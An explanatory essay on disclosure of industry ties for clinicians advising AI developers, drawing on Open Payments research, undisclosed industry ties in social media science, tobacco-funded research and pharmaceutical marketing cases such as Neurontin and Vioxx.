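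For patients, the important question is whether disclosure changed prescribing. Studies of the original law linked it to fewer prescriptions for brand-name drugs, but they covered only certain drugs and regions. In 2021 the register expanded to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and others, which allowed a national test. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these newly covered prescribers with doctors, who were already covered. The generic share of the new group's prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points more than the doctors' share did, a difference of about one prescription in 435. The researchers considered this too small to matter clinically. Generics already made up about 85% of the new group's prescriptions, which left limited room for improvement.

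If an AI register worked the same way, a developer might stop paying for conference dinners and keep its council seats and consulting contracts.

### Studying ties in bulk

Open Payments has been most useful to researchers. *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing Costs* (Perlis and Perlis, 2016) linked its records to prescriptions under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Of 725,169 prescribers in 2013, 47% had received industry payments. The median among doctors who received money was $138, but the average was $1,750 because a few received very large sums. Larger payments were associated with higher prescribing costs. According to The Hospitalist, later research found that cancer doctors who take company money seem more likely, in some settings, to prescribe drugs that guidelines do not recommend.

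These are associations, and a company may pay doctors who already like its drugs. But no individual declaration could have revealed the pattern, because it appears only when someone compares thousands of doctors, including those who were paid nothing.

Technology research has no equivalent register, and a recent study suggests that voluntary declarations miss many ties to industry. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It used public records to identify authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their staff within the journals' disclosure periods of three to five years. It found such ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified a tie from the paper itself in only 20% of all the papers.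 Nearly a third therefore had ties that the paper did not reveal. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had such a tie, but almost all authors with six or more of these papers did. About a third of the academic editors and about 30% of the reviewers who had agreed to be named also had one. None of the published papers disclosed the editors' or reviewers' ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie.

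This is a broad definition of a tie. A psychologist who wrote one paper with a Microsoft researcher four years ago might honestly not regard that as a competing interest when studying teenagers on Instagram. The study can't show that any tie changed a result, but it did find that papers on how people share misinformation had more industry ties than expected, while those on how platforms work had fewer. Companies may have steered researchers away from their products, or they may just have funded people already studying users. Papers on mental health had ties at about the average rate.

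In another respect the figures are probably too low. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Shares, consulting and unrestricted gifts were largely invisible. Bak-Coleman wants journals to audit their social media papers and correct those that broke the rules, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). His team has not released its dataset because it could not anonymize the people in it, so outsiders cannot check individual cases the way they can with Open Payments.

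### Disclosure at AI developers

A psychiatrist's consulting fee from an AI developer would not normally appear in Open Payments, because only drug and device companies and their distributors have to report. Requiring AI developers to report as well would help, but the register would still omit a good deal.

The register's list of recipients does not include psychologists. Only two of the eight original members of OpenAI's wellbeing council, Sara Johansen and Robert Ross, trained as doctors. Professional associations are not on the list either, so the register would not show what four AI developers gave to the American Psychological Association's new centre. Companies must report share options they grant as pay, but the options do not count as an ownership stake until the recipient exercises them. The register would therefore show a clinician's grant, but not whether she still held the options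 years later or what they were then worth.

Computing credits let a researcher run a company's models or use its servers without paying. They are worth money, but a register would need a rule for pricing them. Access to users' conversations has no market price, although, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out, the industry controls the data that scientists need to study its effects. An unpaid council seat involves no payment to report, but it can bring invitations, publicity and perhaps a promotion.

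For now, AI developers and their advisers mostly decide what to reveal. OpenAI disclosed its council members' posts and research interests, but not whether they receive fees or shares, how long they serve or what they must keep confidential.

Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford psychologist and one of the original eight, has disclosed more than the company did. In his Oxford Internet Institute profile, he states that he serves on OpenAI's council and on Google's expert advisory group on youth and technology, and that he "donates any profits to charity". He also names the public bodies that fund his research, lists earlier funders, and mentions that he advised the Sync Digital Wellbeing Program from 2022 to 2024.

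He offers a better declaration than most people in his position. It shows that two competing developers consult him, which may make him less dependent on either. He also has less to gain from fees if he gives them away. The profile describes his project to collect video-game data without relying on direct collaboration with industry, so he evidently takes the problem of access seriously.

But the reader can't tell whether either seat is paid. "Any profits" could mean $50,000 a year or nothing, and the profile does not name the charity. It also does not say when he took the seats or whether he owns shares, sees private data or has agreed to let either company review what he writes. Giving away a fee also does not remove any benefit from access or prestige. These gaps matter because Przybylski publishes on how to study the harms of AI to young people, a subject in which both companies have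 a large stake.

His profile says he "currently" serves on OpenAI's council, but this is uncertain. The profile is undated, though its most recent news item is from December 2025, and by June 2026 OpenAI's page no longer listed him. He may have left after the profile was last updated.

### What a useful declaration would contain

Bak-Coleman and colleagues' own declaration is a good model. It mentions a paid talk at Amazon, conference accommodation that Google and Meta covered, and a $50,000 Meta grant from 2018 on which one author worked without receiving any of the money. It also reports that a research centre to which two of them belong received funding and computing credits from Microsoft. The standard form that medical journals use is another good starting point, since it asks about fees, travel, patents, shares, expert testimony and payments to the author's institution. For a clinician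 who advises an AI developer, a useful declaration would cover:

- **The role:** which developer she advises and on what subject, who selected her, and when the role began and ended.
- **Money:** the amount, or at least a range, including travel and payments to her university or clinic. If she gives the money away, she should name the recipient.
- **Shares and options:** what she and her close family hold, including options not yet exercised, and when they can sell.
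- **Computing credits and other help in kind:** what the developer provides, and its usual price if it has one.
- **Data:** what she can see that other researchers cannot, and whether the developer can withdraw access if it dislikes her findings.
- **Limits on speech:** any duty of confidentiality, any promise not to criticise the company, and any right it has to review or delay her publications.
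- **Other interests:** work for competing developers, a stake in a rival mental-health product, and paid testimony in chatbot lawsuits.
- **Dates:** when she last updated the declaration, with earlier versions still available.

Every item in a disclosure needs an answer, even if it is "none". Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a clinician has no shares or didn't mention them. Developers could publish the answers for all their advisers in one standard format, so that readers could compare them and researchers would not have to piece together advisers' ties from old CVs.

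## Capture without dishonesty: the lesson of tobacco-funded science

Even a complete declaration of interests describes only one person's ties. It can't show which studies went unfunded or which experts a company chose not to invite. *Capture* happens when a body meant to inform or check an industry comes to serve that industry's interests. The body may be a regulator, a professional association, an advisory council or a field of research. Capture doesn't require anyone to lie. If a company funds only the scientists whose questions suit it, and each of them reports her findings accurately, the public will still hear far more about those questions than about others.

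The American tobacco companies are the best-documented case of such capture, even though the companies themselves lied. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), the federal judge Gladys Kessler found that they had schemed to defraud smokers in most, but not all, of the ways the government alleged. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* held them liable under a racketeering law. But the companies also needed the work of many scientists to support their story, and most of those scientists could help without lying, just by doing their jobs.

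### Good research on other subjects

By late 1953, at least five published studies had connected cigarettes with lung cancer. The tobacco companies hired Hill & Knowlton, then the most influential public relations firm in the United States. Its founder, John Hill, had given up smoking for his health a decade earlier. He doubted that advertising could restore confidence because, as the historian Allan Brandt explains in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, everyone knows that advertisements are self-interested, whereas science has a reputation for being disinterested. Hill's staff therefore looked for scientists who already doubted the link, distrusted statistical methods or had another theory of what causes cancer. The companies could give these scientists the money and audience they needed without having to change their minds.

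In 1954 the tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement promoting research, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers," in more than 400 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million readers. In it they accepted "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility" and promised to cooperate closely with those who protect it, as *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts in its comparison of how tobacco and technology companies fund academics. The companies also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to pay for independent studies of smoking and health.

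The council had a Scientific Advisory Board of well-respected researchers. By 1986 it could claim to have spent more than $130 million on research that led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Abdalla and Abdalla accept these numbers and agree that much of the research was good. But most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, such as the basic science of cancer. A biologist with a grant to study how cells divide could do excellent work and publish every result without having to consider cigarettes. The companies still benefited from the funding. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

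Scientists could also honestly disagree about smoking when the council began. According to Kessler, the evidence of harm grew between 1953 and 1964, but scientists reached a consensus only with the US Surgeon General's report in 1964. A board member who called the question open in 1955 may have meant it. The companies, however, privately recognised the growing evidence while they denied it in public. In 1986, 22 years after the Surgeon General's report, the council was still citing eminent scientists who thought the question unresolved.

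### The lawyers' projects

The advisory board did not review everything the council funded. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes how the companies' lawyers began making many of the funding decisions in 1966. Between 1972 and 1991 the council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects", which the lawyers helped to choose, design and publicise. In a 1978 memo, Ernest Pepples, the top lawyer at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, wrote that the council had begun as a public relations effort and had since acquired other uses, including finding "scientists and medical doctors who might serve as industry witnesses".

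After internal documents from Brown & Williamson became available, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (Bero, Barnes and colleagues, 1995) concluded that scientific merit had played little role in the choice of outside projects. Kessler reached a similar view of the lawyers after a trial in which the companies could defend themselves, writing that "they directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake" (quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*).

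Tobacco companies used the same two-track design in 1988, when they founded the Center for Indoor Air Research. The centre had a proper scientific advisory board, which controlled the larger budget, $11.2 million from 1989 to 1993. But 70% of the projects that board approved were about indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. A separate board of tobacco executives awarded $4 million, and almost two-thirds of its projects concerned second-hand smoke. Most of these measured how much smoke people were exposed to rather than how it affected them.

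Six researchers funded by the centre testified at government hearings, and all of them supported the industry's position. One study that witnesses often cited contained altered and fabricated data, according to a congressional subcommittee. An earlier study by the same organisation had a subtler flaw that is more relevant to AI developers. The Tobacco Institute, the companies' trade association, had chosen where the researchers measured the smoke, so the results could be misleading even if every instrument was read correctly. A developer can skew its clinicians' findings in the same way by picking the conversations they grade.

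Sometimes the companies did more than choose the question. To answer an influential 1981 study that linked second-hand smoke to lung cancer in Japan, they commissioned another Japanese study. The published paper, whose only author was an industry consultant, acknowledged financial support from several tobacco companies but did not name the law firm that managed the study or the industry scientist who supervised it. Years later, one of the commissioned study's Japanese investigators, who had not known that the paper existed, reanalysed his own copy of the data. He reported that the consultant had left out data that did not fit and that the full data changed the conclusion, which outsiders could not have learned without his copy.

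### What 106 reviews concluded

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking, the kind of article a legislator with no time to read dozens of studies would probably have read instead. They tested whether a review's quality, topic, year, peer-review status or author's ties to the tobacco industry predicted that it would call passive smoking harmless. Only the industry ties did, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (plausible range 16.4 to 476.5).

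Bero describes this as "about 90 times more likely", a common slip that treats odds as probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 10% of reviews by authors without ties called passive smoking harmless, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 88.4 gives nearly 10 to 1, or about 91% of reviews by authors with ties, which is about nine times as many. Even the bottom of the plausible range would give about 65%, which is still a huge difference. Among the FDA's advisers, members who sat on an advisory board only for the drug's maker had an odds ratio of about 5 for voting its way.

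The comparison can't show that tobacco money changed any author's mind, because the companies sought out people who already agreed with them. Some of these authors might have written the same review without being paid. But this hardly matters to the legislator, who sees the same reviews whether the companies persuaded the authors or just found them. Checking the methods wouldn't have helped her much either, because higher-quality reviews were no less likely to call passive smoking harmless once Barnes and Bero took the authors' ties into account.

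### A foundation with one funder

The 1998 settlement between the tobacco companies and 46 states closed the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. Two years later Philip Morris started a research programme structured much like the Center for Indoor Air Research, and three of its six advisory board members had been affiliated with the centre. Kessler's 2006 judgment barred the American companies from re-creating the closed bodies in form or function, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a study of how tobacco companies take part in scientific events.

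The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World was a more serious attempt to distance research from its funder. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised it about $80 million a year for 12 years. The foundation was a separate legal body with its own board, and the company's role was public. Its first president, Derek Yach, had worked on tobacco control at the World Health Organization (WHO) and in 2001 had co-written an article arguing that academics no longer had any excuse for being naive about tobacco companies' intentions. The WHO refused to work with the foundation, and three public health experts wrote in *The Lancet* that it was not credible.

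Critics could object to the arrangement without showing that the company dictated anyone's results. The foundation put much of its effort into helping smokers switch to less harmful sources of nicotine. That aim was reasonable and could save lives, but it also suited a company that was investing heavily in alternatives to cigarettes. The foundation could award grants without the company's permission, but it had no other income if the company stopped funding it. In 2023 the company made a final payment and the two ended their agreement. The foundation later changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking and said it would take no more tobacco money. If an AI developer endowed a mental-health institute with a single upfront payment, the institute's staff would have less reason to worry about renewal, but the developer would still have chosen the institute's purpose.

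### How honest results add up to a misleading total

Two groups of philosophers have used mathematical models to work out how a company can mislead people without corrupting any scientists. Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, start from the fact that good researchers use different methods, some of which are more likely to favour a company's product. Their example is the drugs that doctors gave heart attack survivors to steady their heartbeat. Some researchers judged these drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular. A large trial in the late 1980s counted deaths instead and found that two of the drugs increased them.

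In Holman and Bruner's model, the company funds researchers whose methods already suit it. These researchers can run more experiments, so their results make up more of the evidence that everyone else learns from. Researchers who publish a lot also get better posts and train more students, so their methods spread.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Ten laboratories study whether heavy chatbot use harms mental health. Five follow ordinary adults for a month and find that 2 in 100 get worse because of the chatbot. The other five follow people with a history of mental illness for a year and find that 10 in 100 do. Every laboratory reports its results accurately. Public money pays for two studies at each laboratory, and the developer then pays for 30 more short studies.

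| Funding | Short studies | Long studies | Average harm per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money, shared equally | 10 | 10 | 6.0 |
| The developer adds 30 short studies | 40 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Next round: public money follows publication counts, and the developer adds 30 again | 46 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Next round: public money follows publication counts, and the developer adds nothing | 16 | 4 | 3.6 |

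In the second row the average harm falls by 40%, although no chatbot has become safer and no scientist has changed her methods. The evidence also looks stronger, because there are now 50 studies instead of 20. In the third and fourth rows, a public agency gives its 20 grants to laboratories in proportion to the number of papers they have published. The short-study laboratories wrote 40 of the 50 papers, so they receive 16 of the grants. The average therefore stays at 3.6 even after the developer has stopped paying. Holman and Bruner similarly warn that independent funding can make the bias worse unless it comes with additional restrictions.

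A careful reviewer would avoid this trap by reporting the short and long studies separately, since they answer different questions, but this works only if someone has funded enough long studies.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models selective publicity, a strategy that doesn't require a company to fund any research. In the model, scientists repeatedly test the option they think is better and share their results with colleagues, and over time the group often settles on the right answer. Policymakers do no tests themselves but listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist can also send them real results, but only those that support the company's view. As a result, the policymakers may become confident in the wrong answer even when the scientists settle on the right one.

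Suppose a new, safer way of answering people in distress helps 60% of them, the old way helps 50%, and the developer would rather keep the old one. Independent researchers run 100 studies of the new way with 10 people in each. By chance alone, about 17 of these studies will find that it helped fewer than half of their participants. If the developer sends legislators only those 17, the legislators will read that the new way helps about 36% of people, even though every study is genuine and unaltered. If the researchers had divided the same 1,000 people into 10 studies of 100, the developer would usually have had no such study to send. Many mental-health experiments on chatbots are small, so this is a practical reason to prefer a few large ones.

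Philosophers often treat models like these as showing only how something could happen, as Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge. Determining whether it has happened in a particular field requires evidence about that field.

### The Grey Hoodie comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla looked for such evidence in computer science. They took their paper's title from Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco-industry effort that included recruiting European scientists with no previous industry ties to speak against rules on second-hand smoke. They used the history of tobacco to identify four things a company can gain by funding academics: a responsible public image, influence over universities' events and decisions, influence over what individual scientists study, and a way to find academics who are receptive to its views. They then looked for parallels at large technology companies, which they took to include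 OpenAI.

Two researchers checked the public records of tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Among those who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish, 19 of 33 (58%) had received research money or an award directly from a large technology company. When they also counted past jobs, internships and support during a doctorate, the number rose to 32 of 33.

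Another 16 ethics researchers had published too little about their funding to classify. In the same paper, among everyone at the four universities who worked on AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding (also 58%) had received money directly from companies. These figures give no sign that companies singled out the people who study ethics. Companies seem to have funded AI researchers in general, and many ethics researchers are AI researchers. The funding may still influence which ethical questions those researchers ask, but the percentages don't measure that.

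Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies set out to influence academia, and say they could not prove it. They think the money distorts research whatever the companies intend, because applicants adjust their proposals to what a funder is likely to support. Some of their other evidence does concern intention. In leaked documents first reported by Reuters, Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. But those scientists were employees, and a professor with a Google grant might never have received such an instruction.

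Abdalla and Abdalla are also unusually frank about why they use tobacco. Early readers could not see how funding might influence research and became defensive, so the two used people's disgust at tobacco companies to make them think harder about it. Disgust is a poor guide to how closely two industries resemble each other, though using it may be good teaching. Mohamed Abdalla discloses a past internship at Google and support from an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry. By the paper's broad definition, he has a tie to a technology company, which evidently did not prevent him from writing the paper.

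### Where AI differs from tobacco

Cigarettes harm almost everyone who smokes them for long enough, so a tobacco company could not honestly find them safe. Chatbots may well help some users and harm others. A study that finds less loneliness among people who talk to a chatbot could be right, and a psychologist who studies whom chatbots help is asking a relevant question. A favourable result is therefore much weaker evidence of capture than it was in tobacco research. It is also harder to tell when researchers are asking too much about benefits and too little about harms, because nobody knows what the right balance would be.

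AI developers have also published unflattering figures. OpenAI released its estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and it worked with MIT on the study that linked heavy use to worse outcomes. By contrast, Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970 and did not publish its evidence that the smoke drifting from a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing, but it chose the timing and released the suicide figures together with news of a safer model. It would also have been harder for OpenAI to admit evidence that ChatGPT had harmed anyone than to release those figures.

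Nobody has found an archive of deceit at an AI developer like the one that litigation opened in the tobacco industry. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* drew on the online library of tobacco papers, which it says holds more than 14 million documents. According to Tobacco Control Laws' summary of *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006), Kessler ordered the companies to keep publishing their internal documents from smoking lawsuits for another 15 years. But in 1990 the public had not seen most of the tobacco archive either. The lack of an AI archive is only weak evidence that developers have behaved better, because few outsiders have been able to look. The lawsuits against OpenAI may change this if they get far enough for the families' lawyers to demand internal papers and the courts allow the public to read them.

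AI research is also easier to capture because developers control data that researchers need. Scientists could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission. They discovered the dangers broadly by asking people how much they or their husbands smoked and waiting to see who fell ill. To compare chatbot users who came to harm with those who did not, researchers would need far more private conversations than users or bereaved families are likely to share, and the developer controls the rest. Abdalla and Abdalla describe critical work on technology companies' systems as nearly impossible without the companies' cooperation, and think that laws could force the companies to be more open. Until then, a developer does not need to fund research to decide which questions researchers can answer.

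### Signs that an outsider can check

Capture is hard to see in one study or one expert, but it leaves patterns, some of them public. The most useful is probably which questions nobody has paid to answer. A reader can look for these by comparing a developer's announced grants and partnerships with the harms that families and states allege in court. OpenAI's plans with the American Psychological Association are mostly about guides for parents, clinicians and schools, whereas the lawsuits are mostly about how ChatGPT behaves in long conversations. One partnership shows little, but if a developer's next ten projects were also about teaching people to use the chatbot wisely, it would be fair to ask why. Readers could make the same comparison for Anthropic's research grants and for institutes that several developers fund together. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did something similar when they counted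 industry ties by topic in social media research.

There may be innocent reasons for a gap. Researchers can't randomly assign suicidal people to a worse chatbot, and private conversations are difficult to share. A developer could help outsiders judge whether a gap is innocent by publishing the subjects of the funding applications it turned down. It could also say whether its scientific panel approves all the research it funds or whether, as at the Council for Tobacco Research, lawyers or executives can commission studies of their own.

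Tobacco companies ran educational programmes to discourage young people from smoking, often together with governments. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, internal documents later revealed that the companies' real purpose was to fight regulation, and the programmes either had no effect or increased smoking. There is no evidence that any AI developer has the same purpose. But outsiders can check whether anyone is measuring the effects of a developer's guide for parents, and whether the developer cites the guide when it argues against a law.

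Departures from a company's advisory council can also be informative. OpenAI's page for its wellbeing council no longer lists two of the original eight members, one of whom joined the company's staff, but numbers this small can easily mislead. If three of eight members were critics and two members left at random, both would be critics about one time in nine. Showing that critics leave sooner would require data from several councils over several years, which outsiders can collect only if companies publish the dates of departures and the reasons for them.

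Finally, outsiders can compare the findings that a developer promotes with everything its researchers and grant holders have found. This is easy when researchers register their studies in advance, because anyone can look up the ones the developer never announced, but much harder when the work is internal. Companies advertise good news, as readers expect. It would be more worrying if a developer stopped reporting a series of internal evaluations just as the scores got worse.

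## Separating medical judgement from sales inside the company

Before a company publishes or withholds a finding, someone inside it must decide whether the finding matters, who should hear about it and whether it should delay a product. Drug companies have spent decades trying to leave those decisions to their doctors rather than to people with sales targets. AI developers could learn from the drug companies' rules, and from several failures that lawsuits have exposed in detail.

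### Medical affairs and its rules

A drug company's *medical affairs* department answers doctors' scientific questions, runs some trials of drugs already on the market, funds medical education and helps to publish research. These departments developed over the past half century in response to US federal rules on separating medical from commercial work, according to *Fostering Competence in Medicines Development*.

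The department's field staff are called *medical science liaisons*. They usually have a degree in medicine or pharmacy, or a doctorate in science, and they visit specialists to discuss research and collect their opinions. Sales representatives also visit doctors, but their job is to persuade doctors to prescribe the company's drugs.

The difference matters most for *off-label* uses, which the regulator has not approved. An American doctor may prescribe a drug off-label, but the company generally may not market it for that use. If a doctor asks about an off-label use unprompted, a liaison may answer with balanced evidence. This exception would be a large loophole in the marketing restriction if liaisons had doctorates but did the work of sales representatives.

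In a joint statement, *Promoting Best Practices for Medical Science Liaisons* (Theron, Britland and colleagues, 2021), four professional bodies set out rules to prevent that. Liaisons should report to medical affairs and have no sales targets. They should choose which experts to meet based on the experts' knowledge and reputation, not on how many prescriptions they might write. A liaison and a sales representative may visit a doctor together to introduce themselves. The liaison normally leaves if the conversation turns commercial, and the representative should leave if it turns to off-label uses.

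Even these rules separate medical work from sales only partly. Liaisons may tell marketing staff what they have learned from doctors, to help with launch plans and "brand plans", and may give commercial colleagues their schedule of visits. The six people who wrote the statement all worked for drug companies, but they worried that some firms had begun to combine medical and sales roles, which they said would "muddy the waters".

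Companies also have medical staff check promotional material. In Britain, the industry's own code requires a doctor or pharmacist to certify it before use. In the United States this is mostly company policy, but a company accused of illegal marketing may have to accept stricter controls in a settlement. It often signs a *corporate integrity agreement* with the federal health department's inspector general, usually for five years. The company promises to appoint a compliance officer, train its staff and pay an outside firm to review its conduct. In return, the government does not exclude it from Medicare and other public programmes, which few drug companies could do without.

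### Neurontin: marketing through medical journals

The FDA approved Neurontin (gabapentin) in 1993 as an add-on treatment for epilepsy. Its maker, Parke-Davis, later part of Pfizer, was not supposed to market it for any other use without first convincing the FDA that it worked for that use.

Parke-Davis found a way around this. In *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, Vedula, Goldman and colleagues (2012) examined more than 20,000 pages of internal documents from lawsuits over the drug. In marketing assessments, the company compared two ways to increase sales for conditions such as migraine and bipolar disorder. An "indication strategy" meant seeking FDA approval, while a "publication strategy" meant running trials and spreading the results through medical journals so that doctors would prescribe the drug without approval. For migraine, the assessment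 recommended the publication strategy because the patent would expire soon after an application, and advised publishing the results "if positive".

Teams from the medical and marketing divisions coordinated articles from Pfizer's foreign affiliates, and a committee then checked that the articles fitted "current product messages". But marketing staff appear to have had the final say on when some results came out. By February 2000, the company had the report of a trial in which Neurontin did not do significantly better than a placebo for nerve pain caused by diabetes. A senior marketing manager wrote that marketing was "not interested at all in having this paper published because it is negative", and a colleague wanted to hold it back until they knew when two more favourable studies would appear.

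The paper's first author was eager to submit it, but the company did not do so until 2002. Reviewers at two journals then criticised its methods and raised concerns about company bias. The results were first summarised in print in 2003, in a review article that pooled the trial with four others and claimed an overall benefit. Another disappointing pain trial was not published in full until 2008, nearly seven years after the company knew the outcome. Of the 20 trials in the analysis, 8 were never published, and Vedula and colleagues found misleading emphasis in 8 of the 12 that were. One email about how to present a weak result had the subject line "spinning Serpell", after the doctor who led the study.

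The medical liaisons were part of the campaign. Parke-Davis advised them in training sessions that "nothing gets a doc more interested in a drug than a study". A liaison could keep to the wording of the rule against promotion by discussing only published research and still do what marketing wanted, because marketing had helped choose what was published.

Some of the people who wrote this analysis worked for the plaintiffs, one as an expert witness and others as lawyers. They also acknowledge they can't tell how much the articles increased prescriptions. But they reproduce the emails, and an online archive holds many of the originals, so readers don't have to rely on their interpretation.

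### Ghostwritten articles

Readers of a medical journal generally assume that an article's named authors wrote it and will answer for it, a safeguard that ghostwriting defeats. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a review of the practice, describes how Parke-Davis commissioned two communications companies to produce articles on Neurontin's off-label uses. The companies paid clinicians to work with ghostwriters. An earlier analysis linked seven published articles to sponsorship by one of these companies; four favoured the drug and three were neutral.

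The neutral articles suggest that at least some of the clinicians kept their own judgement. But even a neutral article brings an unapproved use to doctors' attention, and the clinicians were working from a plan the company had paid for.

A third company, Medical Action Communications, drafted the review that pooled the five pain trials. Along with the draft, it supplied a list of "key messages", including Neurontin's "excellent safety and tolerability record", and its staff answered the journal's reviewers. The published article contained the messages but did not mention the company. An editor who asked the named authors about their financial ties might have received truthful answers without learning who wrote the text.

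### ADVANTAGE: a trial with two purposes

Merck's ADVANTAGE trial began in 1999, shortly before the painkiller Vioxx went on sale. About 600 primary-care doctors gave 5,557 patients with arthritis either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen, for three months to compare how well their stomachs tolerated each drug. Fewer patients stopped taking Vioxx (5.9%) than naproxen (8.1%). The *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the results in 2003, and Merck withdrew Vioxx the following year because of its link to heart attacks and strokes.

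*The ADVANTAGE seeding trial* (Hill, Ross and colleagues, 2008) concludes from internal documents that Merck's ADVANTAGE study of Vioxx was a seeding trial, a study that looks like research but mainly exists to get doctors used to prescribing a drug. The paper found that Merck's marketing division had designed the trial, handled its data and hidden its purpose from the patients, the doctors and the ethics boards that approved it. The sales force nominated doctors it thought it could influence, and marketing staff later tracked how often they prescribed Vioxx, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug maker Merck’s marketing project passed off as research, physicians say* (2008). An employee wrote that it might be a seeding study, "but let's not call it that in our internal documents".

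Merck's research laboratories normally oversaw company trials. Edward Scolnick, who ran the laboratories, objected to this one as "intellectually redundant" and "extremely dangerous", but it went ahead anyway.

Merck rejects this account. In *Bad seed?* (2008), a report for people who serve on ethics boards, Merck's Jonathan Edelman says that the medical and scientific affairs department of its US division designed and ran the trial, and that the heads of clinical research, biostatistics and regulatory affairs approved it. He adds that in 1998 it was still unclear whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach. In his view, an award nomination that praised marketing staff for the trial referred only to their use of its results. Hill and his colleagues had been paid consultants to people suing Merck, though a charitable foundation funded their article.

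In a statement reported by the trade magazine MM+M, Edelman complained that Hill's team had failed to distinguish the scientific and marketing departments of Merck's US organisation. This defence offers limited reassurance, because if both departments belonged to the same organisation, a separate medical department could have run the trial while answering to executives who needed Vioxx to sell. The sign-offs may have been genuine too, since a head of biostatistics can confirm that a trial has enough patients without asking why the company wants to run it.

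When Scolnick objected, he was worried that the study might give the FDA data that would cause problems for Vioxx, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Merck faces another round of criticism* (2008). Edelman says that Scolnick was referring to the results on heart disease. On either reading, a senior scientist who opposes a marketing project may be protecting the product as much as the patients. The power to put a project on hold would therefore help users only if the person who has it is responsible for their safety.

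The *Annals* had published the trial without knowing about its marketing purpose. Sox, its editor, and Rennie, a colleague at another journal, argued in *Seeding Trials* (2008) that such trials depend on deception, because few patients or doctors would knowingly take risks to help a company sell a drug. They doubted that asking companies about their motives would work, and suggested asking whether the study addresses an important question that earlier research has not settled. Outsiders could apply the same test if an AI developer gave 600 therapists free access to a chatbot and asked each to try it with nine patients. The developer might want to learn something, or it might want the therapists to get into the habit of recommending its product.

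### Have the rules worked?

The evidence on whether later rules improved conduct is mixed. In 2003, the inspector general told drug companies that research on approved drugs must not be "simply a pretext to generate prescriptions". In 2004, Parke-Davis's parent company, Warner-Lambert, pleaded guilty over its marketing of Neurontin and agreed to pay more than $430 million. Pfizer, which by then owned Warner-Lambert, signed an integrity agreement. Five years later, Pfizer paid $2.3 billion to settle claims that it had illegally marketed other drugs, including Lyrica, Neurontin's successor. Federal prosecutors said that other parts of Pfizer had been breaking the same laws while the company was negotiating the Neurontin settlement. Pfizer's new integrity agreement required the chief compliance officer to report directly to the chief executive.

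In Japan, a series of scandals starting in 2012 involving doctors and drug companies' sales departments led companies to set up medical affairs departments independent of sales (Maeda, 2021, *Medical Affairs in Pharmaceutical Companies and Related Pharmaceutical Regulations in Japan*). This is evidence that more companies have adopted the separation, but it doesn't show whether the separation works.

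Rules on pay may be especially hard to keep. *Measuring the Impact of Medical Science Liaisons* (Dyer, Hyder and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Medical Science Liaison Society's 2024 survey of 1,023 people in medical affairs. Asked how companies should measure a liaison's impact, 41% chose "the combined contribution to the company's overall targets", the most popular answer. Those targets need not be sales targets, and people who chose to answer an online survey may not be typical. But a liaison whose review depends on company targets has a reason to care about sales, even if there is nothing about sales in her contract.

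The best evidence of improvement is Oostrom's finding that the bias in published trials towards manufacturers' psychiatric drugs shrank once journals required advance registration. Outsiders can check a public register, which they can't do with a company's internal reporting lines.

The known failures are also a biased sample. *What did the scientific literature learn from internal company documents*, a review of research based on such documents, notes that most of them came out through lawsuits and that they cover only a handful of products in any depth. When a medical director quietly stops a misleading advertisement, nobody sues over it, so these documents are unlikely to include such successes. The Neurontin and Vioxx cases can therefore show how separation fails, but we can't use them to estimate how often it fails.

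### What only insiders can see

Doctors who work for drug companies can reasonably argue that their presence there makes patients safer. A family doctor might see one patient react badly to a drug and dismiss it. The company may hear of fifty such patients from fifty doctors, and medical liaisons are supposed to pass on every report within 24 hours, even if no one believes the drug was responsible. The law also requires companies to have drug-safety officers, who have more formal duties. Insiders can also expose wrongdoing. David Franklin, the whistleblower whose lawsuit led to Warner-Lambert's guilty plea, had been a medical liaison at Parke-Davis.

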